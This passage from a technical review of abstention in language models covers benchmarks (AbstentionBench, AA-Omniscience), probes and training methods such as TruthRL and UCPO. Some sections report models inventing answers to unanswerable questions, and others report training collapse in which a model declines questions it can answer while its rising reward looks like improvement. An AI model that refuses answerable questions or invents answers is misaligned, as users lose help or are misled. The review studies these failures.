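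The system needs a second score to detect false premises, and when that score is weak, the system may abstain on many sound questions. On CREPE, Wagner set probe thresholds so that the system would answer at most 15% of false-premise questions. The thresholds passed the required statistical check for four of the five models, but these systems answered only 9% to 25% of sound questions.

On SelfAware, where the probes were much stronger, he combined a confidence threshold with a separate threshold for answerability. With Llama-3.1-8B and the same limits on both kinds of error, this rule kept 12 of the model's right answers (75%), compared with 5 (31%) for a confidence threshold alone. The test contained only 16 right answers.

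The second threshold may also fail in a new domain, even if its score still ranks questions fairly well. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, averaged a model's activations over questions that a passage could answer and over questions it couldn't, then used the difference as a direction. A question's score is how far its own activations lie along that direction. They learnt directions from four passage-based datasets and applied them to SelfAware and CREPE, first with the original threshold and then with a threshold adjusted for the new dataset:

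| Direction learnt from | SelfAware F1, original threshold | SelfAware F1, adjusted threshold | CREPE F1, original threshold | CREPE F1, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.67 | 74.46 | 45.97 | 61.85 |
| RepLiQA | 54.14 | 78.67 | 36.94 | 61.23 |
| Natural Questions | 56.74 | 74.25 | 42.74 | 60.37 |
| MuSiQue | 46.03 | 71.30 | 35.56 | 59.12 |

Moving the threshold, without changing the direction, raised F1 by 18 to 25 points on SelfAware and 16 to 24 on CREPE. Much of the apparent failure to transfer therefore came from a badly placed threshold. CREPE scores stayed near 60 even after the adjustment, so the ranking was also weak for false-premise questions. Adjusting the threshold requires labelled examples of the new kind of question, which a developer won't have collected unless they expected such questions.

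## Chat and reasoning models on the 20 datasets of AbstentionBench

Most people use language models without a probe or confidence threshold, so the model's training and prompt determine when it abstains. In June 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta published *AbstentionBench*, which tests whether models abstain on questions that have no good direct answer.

### The questions and the judge

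The researchers looked through 183 papers on abstention and uncertainty in language models and shortlisted 82 datasets. They kept 17 in which a model should decline at least some of the questions. Sixteen of these, including SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ, cover general topics, and the other, UMWP, consists of math word problems.

AbstentionBench also includes three datasets made from GSM8K, the mathematics parts of MMLU, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They pair each problem that gives background before its final question with a copy that leaves the background out. One copy asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, but doesn't give the ladder's length.

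The originals are the answerable half of these datasets. MediQ, a medical dataset, similarly pairs questions with and without the patient's details, and most of the others already included answerable questions. For FreshQA, a dataset of questions about current events, the researchers compared the October and December 2024 editions and labelled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions.

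A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each reply is an abstention. The definition is broad enough to include asking for clarification, correcting a premise, and even answering with a clear caveat. The judge's prompt also includes a label for whether abstention was appropriate, with a warning that the label may be wrong. This is a questionable choice, because a judge that relies on the label will overstate how well models do.

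To check the judge, three annotators labelled 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. On the half kept for testing, the judge agreed with the annotators 88% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points. It flagged 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the replies it flagged were real abstentions. None of the 300 replies came from a reasoning model or from the mathematics and science datasets, which are central to the paper's best-known finding.

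### Recall by model and by dataset

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. *AbstentionBench* gives these averages for 12 chat and reasoning models, all from 2024 or early 2025:

| Model | Recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | 77% |
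| o1 (reasoning) | 66% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 69% |
| OLMo 7B | 54% | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 46% | 81% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 43% | 80% |

Model size made little difference to recall. Llama 3.1 405B has about fifty times as many parameters as the 8B version, but its recall was only 2 points higher.

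On most datasets, nearly all of the models' abstentions were appropriate. As with the false-premise challenges in Wagner's test, that share would be lower in ordinary use if fewer of the questions were unanswerable.

Recall varied far more between datasets than between chat models. It was nearly perfect on BIG-Bench Known Unknowns, which includes questions about the future and unsolved problems, and close to zero on MediQ. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper gives recall by category:

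| Category | Recall |
|---|---|
| Answer may have changed since training | 95% |
| Unclear what the user means | 82% |
| Answer unknown | 79% |
| Subjective | 73% |
| Context lacks key details | 69% |
| False premise | 53% |

Some of this variation may come from the question format. The same model's recall was 91% on the altered GSM8K problems, 70% on MMLU mathematics and 53% on GPQA, although the researchers removed the background from all three in the same way. GSM8K asks for a free-form answer, while the other two list options, which encourages the model to pick one. MediQ is also multiple-choice, so its low recall can't be attributed to its medical subject alone.

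These differences in a model's behaviour don't measure the effect of domain shift, because the training data is mostly unknown. A model may do badly on MediQ because medical questions with missing details are unfamiliar, or because it was trained on many exams where one option is always right. The Tülu models are a partial exception, because their training data is public and includes questions from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's datasets. The paper treats this overlap as a possible source of bias. Researchers could also use it to compare how much Tülu's training improved abstention on CoCoNot and on datasets outside its training data.

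### What each stage of training adds

The Tülu developers released a version of their models after each stage of training, which accounts for the remaining eight models in the benchmark:

| Stage | Recall, 8B | Recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 49% |
| After imitating example replies | 43% | 57% |
| After learning which replies people prefer | 53% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 51% | 66% |

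In the last stage, the model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is right, as in mathematics. The drop at this stage is only 1 or 2 points, though Kirichenko and colleagues call it surprising. The first stage sharply reduced recall on questions whose context lacks key details, perhaps because few of the example replies were to such questions.

### The fall after reasoning training

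The paper's best-known result is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. This figure comes from comparing two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. Recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1. These drops of 20 and 28 percentage points average 24 points. In relative terms, the reasoning models abstained on about a third fewer unanswerable questions.

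Recall also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is meant to help. Accuracy on answerable questions rose for s1.1, as expected. DeepSeek R1 Distill's accuracy on these questions rose considerably on GPQA but fell slightly on GSM8K and UMWP, where Llama 3.3 was already above 97%.

Two pairs of models are a small sample. OpenAI's o1 had the same recall as Llama 3.3, which suggests that a reasoning model doesn't have to abstain so rarely, but OpenAI has not released a matching chat model for comparison.

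The researchers also varied how long the models reasoned. They limited s1.1 to between 512 and 4,096 reasoning tokens before making it answer. With more reasoning, its accuracy improved, but its abstention recall fell on UMWP and did not improve on GSM8K. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed a similar pattern on GPQA and MMLU mathematics. For o1, the effort setting made little difference on GSM8K or MMLU mathematics. On GPQA, its recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, so more reasoning did not consistently reduce abstention.

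A long system prompt raised recall for both chat and reasoning models with little loss of precision. The prompt tells the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient, to question false assumptions, and to choose from a list of options only if the question is well specified. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

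### Why reasoning models abstain less

The researchers hypothesise that the rewards used in reasoning training favour definite answers. If every training problem has a right answer, "I don't know" is never rewarded. The Tülu results support this only weakly, because reinforcement learning reduced those models' recall so little. Moreover, s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill learnt their reasoning by imitating written solutions, not directly from such rewards. They could have picked up the habit of giving definite answers from solutions that always end in one.

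The test may also have contributed. To get a final answer from the two reasoning models, the researchers added the words "Final Answer" after the reasoning, but they didn't add them for the chat models. These words call for a definite answer, and a short reply leaves little room for the caveats that count as abstention. It is unclear how much of the 24 points this explains.

Another possibility is that the models notice the problem but answer anyway. In the ladder example, s1.1's reasoning mentions several times that the length is missing, then tries various lengths and chooses option B. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more abstentions, but more of them were on answerable questions.

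Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested this last explanation on five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used SUM, a set of competition mathematics problems altered to have no solution, for example by deleting a key fact. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved, but DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B did so on only 16.9% of the unanswerable test problems. It invented an answer on 27.8% and reached the 10,000-token limit while still reasoning on the other 55.3%. Most of its failures therefore wasted time and money but didn't mislead the user.

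The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would have run out of tokens, it answered "I don't know" at least once. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the correct reason. However, this request reveals that something is wrong with the problem, so the models may not have identified the flaw before being asked.

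Liu and colleagues also trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems from SUM. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right more than 80% of the time by the end. But by then, the model may have written that information is missing, and a probe could be picking up those words. The probes were also trained and tested on the same dataset, and Kamiński and colleagues found that probes for one kind of unanswerable question can fail on another.

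The probes were still useful as a trigger. When a probe's score passed a threshold, the system inserted a warning that the problem might lack information and an instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if so. On SUM's test set, with 284 problems of each kind, this gave:

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems, before | After | Accuracy on answerable problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
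| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

When its reasoning was cut short without the warning, R1 Distill Llama 8B abstained on only 26.1% of the unanswerable problems, and its invented answers rose from 27.8% to 33.4%. Long reasoning is therefore not the only cause of the failures, and a model forced to stop early may guess sooner.

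Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, used the visible reasoning instead of a probe. Their system counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" and stops the model when they become unusually frequent. To set the threshold, a developer needs only reasoning on answerable problems. For example, to limit the chance of wrongly stopping on an answerable problem to 5%, a developer with 99 examples records the highest frequency in each and uses the 95th smallest of these values. The 5% limit is guaranteed only if new answerable problems resemble the old ones. To test the method when they differ, the researchers took their calibration and test problems from different domains. They report that it still worked, especially in mathematics.

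### Models that can search

Search should help a model that lacks a fact, but it can't supply an answer that doesn't exist. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without access to Wikipedia. They paired unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and content, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?". The table gives averages over the nine models:

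| Category | Right answers, no search | Right answers, search | Abstention, no search | Abstention, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% | 60.2% | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | 73.8% | 80.6% | 27.7% | 22.0% |

The "right answers" columns cover the answerable questions, and the "abstention" columns cover the unanswerable ones. Search raised the right-answer scores much more than it lowered the abstention scores. Most of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell by more than half. The other eight models lost an average of 2.5 points, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly.

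Reasoning effort had an even smaller effect. Raising it from low to high on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, reduced abstention from 46.6% to 45.4%, while the cost of each correct response nearly tripled. *AbstentionBench* also found a drop, but its 24 points were far larger. This comparison was between effort settings on one model, whereas the earlier one was between models with different training.

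The documents that the search returns seem to matter more. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort them into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there was none. The six models in this test abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when every document seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when every document suggested there was none. Part of this gap may arise because questions well known to have no answer are easier to recognize. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested there was no answer, since people mostly write about what they know. Adding ten artificial documents of this type for every question raised abstention by 3.6 points, perhaps because the search often ranked them too low.

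Prompts worked better. Showing the models examples of good abstention raised their average abstention rate from 50.2% to 63.4%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%. GPT-4o-mini abstained less after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation, so a test that asks each question separately may overstate how often a model abstains in a long conversation.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

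Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* and the same site's pages for FreshQA, QAQA, BBQ and BIG-Bench Known Unknowns list results from May 2026 for three models released in late 2025. They appear next to the results of *TIAR* (2026), a method for training models to abstain, whose developers probably ran the tests. The table gives recall:

| Dataset | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
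|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP (mathematics with missing information) | 67.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| FreshQA (answers that have changed) | 35.7% | 73.2% | 19.6% |
| QAQA (questionable assumptions) | 59.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions about stereotypes) | 84.3% | 100% | 96.1% |
| BIG-Bench Known Unknowns | 95.7% | 100% | 82.6% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of at most about 100 questions per dataset, roughly half of them unanswerable, so small differences mean little. Still, these models were far from reliable on questions with false premises and on incomplete mathematics problems. Like the older models, they did much better on known unknowns.

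The FreshQA row needs more caution because the original labels mark a question as unanswerable if its answer changed in late 2024. A model trained in 2025 may know the new answer and be right to give it. If the 2026 test kept those labels, Gemini 3's 19.6% could partly reflect more recent knowledge.

Having an option to decline makes a large difference even for a current model. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave Claude models research questions with the data needed to answer them, then removed the data. Without an option to say that the data were insufficient, Claude Opus 5.5 still got credit for the original answer in 85% of cases. With the option, it declined in 59% of cases and got credit for the original answer in 37%. It never chose the option when the data were present.

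### Answering, declining and erring by subject

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) covers a different reason to abstain, which is that the model doesn't know a fact. Its 6,000 questions span 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining counts as zero.

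The other rates follow by subtraction from a model's accuracy and score. The first two rows below use figures from an earlier leaderboard by Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. The last row uses the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in October 2026. Partly right answers count as declined here.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
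| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 40% | 4% | 96% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 77% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 90% | 24% |

Between the two Gemini models, the share of right answers hardly changed, but wrong answers fell by almost half. If both models can answer roughly the same questions correctly, nearly all of the additional refusals replaced errors. Abstention can therefore improve a lot without accuracy improving. Claude Fable 5.1's figures aren't directly comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. The highest score on that version is 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon.

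Increasing model size improves accuracy on this test more than it improves abstention. When the benchmark was launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that larger models tended to know more, but that Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less often when it didn't know. Results also differed by subject, with models from three companies leading across the six domains. A developer choosing a model for legal questions should therefore look at its results in law as well as its overall score.

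Current models also differ widely in how often they abstain within a single subject. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, with the option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models did so about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and OpenAI's Astra 63%. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The small rise is partly to be expected, because a model that doesn't know the right answer can't notice that it is missing. But it also means that a model's abstention rate in this subject is a poor guide to whether it can tell when none of the options is right.

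## Training a model to abstain compared with thresholding its confidence

A chat model's abstention rate is usually a by-product of its general training. In abstention training, a developer trains a model specifically to decline questions it would get wrong. Post-hoc selection instead uses a confidence threshold to decide which questions to decline. Until recently, researchers developed the two approaches separately and measured them differently, so it was hard to tell which one led to better abstention decisions.

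### R-Tuning and the questions a model gets wrong

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model the correct answer to every training question, including questions about facts it never learnt. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue that this teaches the model to guess. They first have the model answer each training question once. They then fine-tune it on responses that contain the correct answer, a question asking whether the model is sure, and either "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

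For example, if the model answered that Australia's capital was Sydney, its training target would be "Canberra", followed by "I am unsure". The training therefore supplies the missing fact and marks it as uncertain. When the trained model outputs "unsure" for a new question, the system can treat this as an abstention.

To test R-Tuning on unfamiliar subjects, the researchers trained models on half of the subjects in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and tested them on the other half. They did the same with MMLU. They measured average precision, which rises when a model gets more questions right or ranks its right answers higher. On familiar subjects, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning for all three models on both datasets. On unfamiliar subjects, it did better in four of the six comparisons. The largest model, LLaMA-13B, gained 13 points on ParaRel and 10 on MMLU, but LLaMA-7B lost 3.5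 points on ParaRel.

### TruthRL and the value of an abstention

*R-Tuning* labels each question once, before training, so the labels can become outdated as the model learns. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using reinforcement learning. Another language model grades the model's current responses, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This is Kalai and colleagues' exam scoring with the cutoff at 50%.

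The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and compares their rewards. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The table works this out for groups of five:

| Responses in the group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of an abstention | Advantage of an error |
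|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 1 abstention | +0.5 | −2 | – |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 3 errors | +1.75 | +0.5 | −0.75 |
| 1 abstention, 4 errors | – | +2 | −0.5 |

The model thus learns to abstain less on questions it usually gets right and more on those it usually gets wrong. If abstentions earned −1 like errors, every response in the last group would earn the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from it. When Wei and colleagues tried this, the model almost stopped abstaining.

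They trained only on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, but also tested on three other datasets. The table converts their results for Llama 3.1 8B, which received retrieved documents with each question, into coverage and risk:

| Test dataset | Coverage before training | Risk before training | Coverage with TruthRL | Risk with TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 92.3% | 47.1% | 76.0% | 25.5% |
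| Natural Questions | 95.6% | 53.0% | 78.6% | 31.7% |
| HotpotQA | 93.6% | 52.4% | 67.2% | 22.2% |
| MuSiQue | 85.5% | 85.4% | 30.9% | 51.5% |

Risk fell sharply on all three unfamiliar datasets. But on MuSiQue, the trained model still gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones, so it would have scored better under the reward it was trained on by abstaining on every question.

TruthRL solved 84.6% of the school math problems in GSM8K, got 12.7% wrong and declined 2.7%, while a version of R-Tuning declined 91.3%. In this version, the model learnt to reply "I don't know" to any training question it had failed in all 256 attempts.

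Much of the R-Tuning model's failure seems to come from lost mathematical ability rather than extreme caution. The original model solved 83% of the problems, but fine-tuning it on CRAG's answers without any abstentions reduced that to 16.3%. The R-Tuning model attempted few problems and got most of those wrong, so declining was more reasonable than it would have been for the original model.

### UCPO and rewards that change during training

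A fixed reward for abstaining can also make a model abstain too rarely or too often. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave right answers 1 point, errors 0, and abstentions 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B was usually right and hardly ever learnt to abstain. Llama 3.1 8B was usually wrong and, with an abstention reward of at least 0.5, ended up abstaining almost every time. Training compares each response's reward with the others in its group, which discourages abstaining when most of the others are right and encourages it when most are wrong.

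UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other. It then sets an abstention's advantage to a right answer's advantage multiplied by a factor that depends on the group. If R, W and U are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the factor is

W/(U + W) × (1 − U) − R/(R + W) × U.

With 2 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 2 abstentions, the factor is 0.42, so the model learns to abstain more on that question. With 4 right answers, 1 wrong one and 3 abstentions, it is −0.14, and the model learns to abstain less. Zeng and colleagues report that this adjustment kept the model from abstaining too often or too rarely.

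### Comparing models at the same coverage

A model can make fewer errors just by answering fewer questions, so in October 2026 Zhang and colleagues compared abstention training with post-hoc selection at matched coverage. If an abstention-trained model answered 70% of the test questions, they took the 70% of answers that the other system was most confident about and compared the two systems' risks.

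They also split each method's risk into two parts. If the original model answers all N questions with a risk of r₀, it makes r₀N errors. Training then corrects some answers and makes others wrong, which removes a net F errors among the questions the model still answers. Abstaining on questions the original model got wrong removes another W errors, leaving r₀N − F − W.

At coverage c, the system answers cN questions and withholds (1 − c)N. Let g be the net gain in right answers as a share of the questions answered, so F = g × cN. Let d be the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong, so W = d × (1 − c)N. Dividing the remaining errors by cN gives the risk:

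r(c) = r₀/c − g − ((1 − c)/c) × d

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the system answers 70. If 24 of the 30 withheld answers are wrong, 16 errors remain among the 70 answers, so the risk is 22.9%. In the formula, this is 0.4/0.7 − 0 − (0.3/0.7) × 0.8. If training also corrects a net 3.5 answers, only 12.5 errors remain and the risk is 17.9%. Withholding 30 answers at random would remove only 12 errors on average and leave the risk at 40%.

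At a given coverage, two methods applied to the same model can therefore differ in risk only through g and d. But g and d don't completely separate better answers from better abstention decisions. If training makes a correct answer wrong and the model then abstains on that question, g doesn't fall. A model that is good at choosing which questions to answer can thus seem to have become better at answering them.

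### TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers

The October 2026 experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The models received no documents. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset, with post-hoc selection applied to the original models at TruthRL's coverage:

| Abstention rule | Withheld answers that were wrong | Net gain in right answers, as a share of answers given |
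|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 59.5% | 0% |
| P(True) | 74.8% | 0% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |

TruthRL looks much better at abstaining than a threshold on token probability, but no better than a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Its remaining advantage is that it answers more questions correctly.

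The results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA are close to the worked example. The original model got about 40% of the questions wrong, and TruthRL's coverage was 72.7%. The share of withheld answers that were wrong was similar for semantic entropy (86.8%) and TruthRL (86.2%). But TruthRL's risk was lower, at 16.2% compared with 22.1% for semantic entropy, because TruthRL had a net gain of 6.1% in right answers.

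This comparison is somewhat unfair to post-hoc selection because TruthRL, unlike the original model, had trained on thousands of questions from the test dataset. But TruthRL needed only one response per question, while semantic entropy needed ten extra samples.

### Training for accuracy, then selecting

Zhang and colleagues therefore applied post-hoc selection to better-trained models. They trained each model with the same algorithm and questions as TruthRL, but with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then withheld low-confidence answers, measuring confidence with either semantic entropy or a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether the answer is right. They call this method TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select").

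Each row below matches the coverage of one abstention-trained model and gives the average risk over the nine combinations:

| Abstention-trained model | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

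R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a confidence threshold on the original model, which had no extra training. The comparison may underestimate R-Tuning, because the 2026 paper used only its final choice between "sure" and "unsure". The 2023 paper ranked answers partly by the probability of "sure", and a developer could also set a threshold on that probability.

TruthRL was much harder to beat. The table shows it with its usual abstention reward of 0, but the researchers also trained versions with rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. Across all 27 comparisons with the three versions, the accuracy-trained model with a probe had lower risk in 17, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. With semantic entropy instead of the probe, its risk was only 0.2 points lower on average.

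The 1.5 points come entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three. On that model, the probe version won all nine comparisons, by an average of 5.1 points. On the other two models, it won 8 of 18 and had a slightly higher average risk than TruthRL. The 27 comparisons overlap heavily because the three versions of TruthRL had similar coverage and were tested on the same questions. The results show that training for accuracy and then selecting is competitive with TruthRL, but not that it is better in general.

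Accuracy training raised the share of questions answered correctly by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every combination. With Llama, however, it often made three confidence scores (token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy) much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was more stable, probably because the researchers fitted a new one to each trained model.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by withholding some of the answers TruthRL gives. On Qwen3-8B, TruthRL with a probe did about as well on TriviaQA as the accuracy-trained model with a probe. On Natural Questions and PopQA, it was sometimes better at low coverage but worse near TruthRL's normal coverage. The combination can't raise coverage above TruthRL's own, because a model that has declined gives no answer to recover.

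### Why changing the reward hardly changes coverage

A developer can move a post-hoc confidence threshold at any time, but the obvious way to adjust TruthRL's coverage is to retrain the model with a different abstention reward. If the reward for abstaining is *a*, a system that maximizes expected reward should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. That cutoff is 25% for a reward of −0.5, 50% for 0, and 75% for 0.5, so coverage should fall considerably as the reward rises.

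In the October 2026 experiment, changing the reward for abstaining barely affected coverage. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, coverage was 79.1%, 78.1% and 76.7% at the three rewards. Coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama on PopQA, where coverage rose from 38.2% to 45.5% as the reward for abstaining increased, although it should have fallen.

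In a test on Qwen2.5-7B with lower abstention rewards, the model answered nearly every question when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for an error. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further made little difference.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) offers two explanations for why developers can lose control of how often a model answers. The first is how GRPO scales rewards. If only one response in a group gives an answer and the rest abstain, its advantage depends on whether it is right but not on the size of the penalty for being wrong, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

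The same arithmetic applies to a group with four errors and one abstention. With an abstention reward of 0, the abstention's advantage is +2 and each error's is −0.5. With a reward of −0.9, the abstention scores only 0.1 more than an error, but dividing by the much smaller standard deviation again gives +2 and −0.5. At −1, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is 0. Above −1, the size of the abstention reward matters only in groups that contain right answers, errors and abstentions. This fits both the jump between −1 and −0.9 and the small changes after it.

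The other explanation is that training can become stuck when a model rarely answers. Che and colleagues treat the decision to answer as a binary choice in which the model answers with probability p. The reward's effect on this choice is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should raise the answer rate again, but the paper proves that the penalty's effect is multiplied by the same factor. Both effects therefore shrink as p approaches 0.

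A model learns to abstain even on questions it knows if answering every training question would lose points on average and its decision to answer depends partly on something all questions share. Errors on hard questions then make it less likely to answer any question. The average reward rises towards zero as the model abstains more, so to a developer watching the reward, the model would appear to be improving.

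To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions and tracked its responses to 500 other questions that it could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In control runs where hard questions no longer contributed to the reward signal, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with the 7B model, the probability of answering also fell sharply within ten steps, but the model began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

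TruthRL didn't collapse like this in the October comparison. Qwen2.5-7B originally got only about 20% of PopQA questions right, so answering all of them would have lost points on average. Yet after eight passes through the training data, TruthRL still answered 19.7% of the questions, and it answered more on easier datasets. This may be because Che and colleagues made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, whereas TruthRL's models reasoned before deciding. The scaling of rewards better explains coverage that stays moderate whatever the reward.

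Poor grading may also cause excessive abstention. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with a simple rule instead of a language model, TruthRL abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. If the rule marked correct answers wrong because of their wording, training would have favored abstaining even on questions the model could answer correctly.

It's also unclear why Wei and colleagues found coverage easier to control. On CRAG, raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5 reduced coverage from 84.6% to 76.0% and then to 66.3%. Their models could use retrieved documents and were trained on different questions, but neither paper tests whether these differences matter.

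Che and colleagues' own remedy is similar to post-hoc selection. During training, the model answers every question and learns to report its confidence. The developer applies a threshold only afterwards. With this method, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%.

### What matched coverage leaves out in a new domain

In the October 2026 comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions or TriviaQA or 5,000 from PopQA, and tested it only on other questions from the same dataset. They also fitted each probe on graded answers to questions from that dataset. A developer facing a new domain wouldn't have graded answers from that domain, and the study didn't test whether a probe fitted on one dataset works on another. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, probes seldom beat a simple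 token score on datasets they hadn't been trained on.

Semantic entropy needs no graded answers, so it is the easier version to move to a new domain. But it matched TruthRL only on familiar data, and training Llama for accuracy made semantic entropy less effective.

Results from *TruthRL* give some idea of how good a confidence score would have to be. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG for accuracy alone. That model answered almost everything and got more questions right than TruthRL on all four datasets. The last column shows what share of its withheld answers would have to be wrong for it to match TruthRL's risk at the same coverage:

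| Test dataset | Risk of the accuracy-trained model, answering almost everything | TruthRL's coverage | Withheld answers that would have to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 39.6% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions | 40.5% | 78.6% | 72.9% |
| HotpotQA | 37.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| MuSiQue | 73.8% | 30.9% | 83.9% |

On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a confidence score could be much less precise than on CRAG and still match TruthRL. On MuSiQue, even withholding answers at random would reach about 74%. Post-hoc selection could therefore remain competitive on these datasets if its confidence score became somewhat worse, but neither study measured whether it would.

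Matching coverage also avoids the problem of choosing a threshold before the domain shifts. In the October comparison, the researchers set each threshold on the test questions so that both systems answered the same number. A deployed system has to use a threshold chosen earlier, which may not suit the new domain. TruthRL reduced its coverage from 76% on CRAG to 31% on the much harder MuSiQue without any labels from that dataset. A fair test under domain shift would fix the confidence threshold on CRAG as well, then compare both systems' coverage and risk on MuSiQue.

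## Models taught to abstain on one kind of question and tested on another

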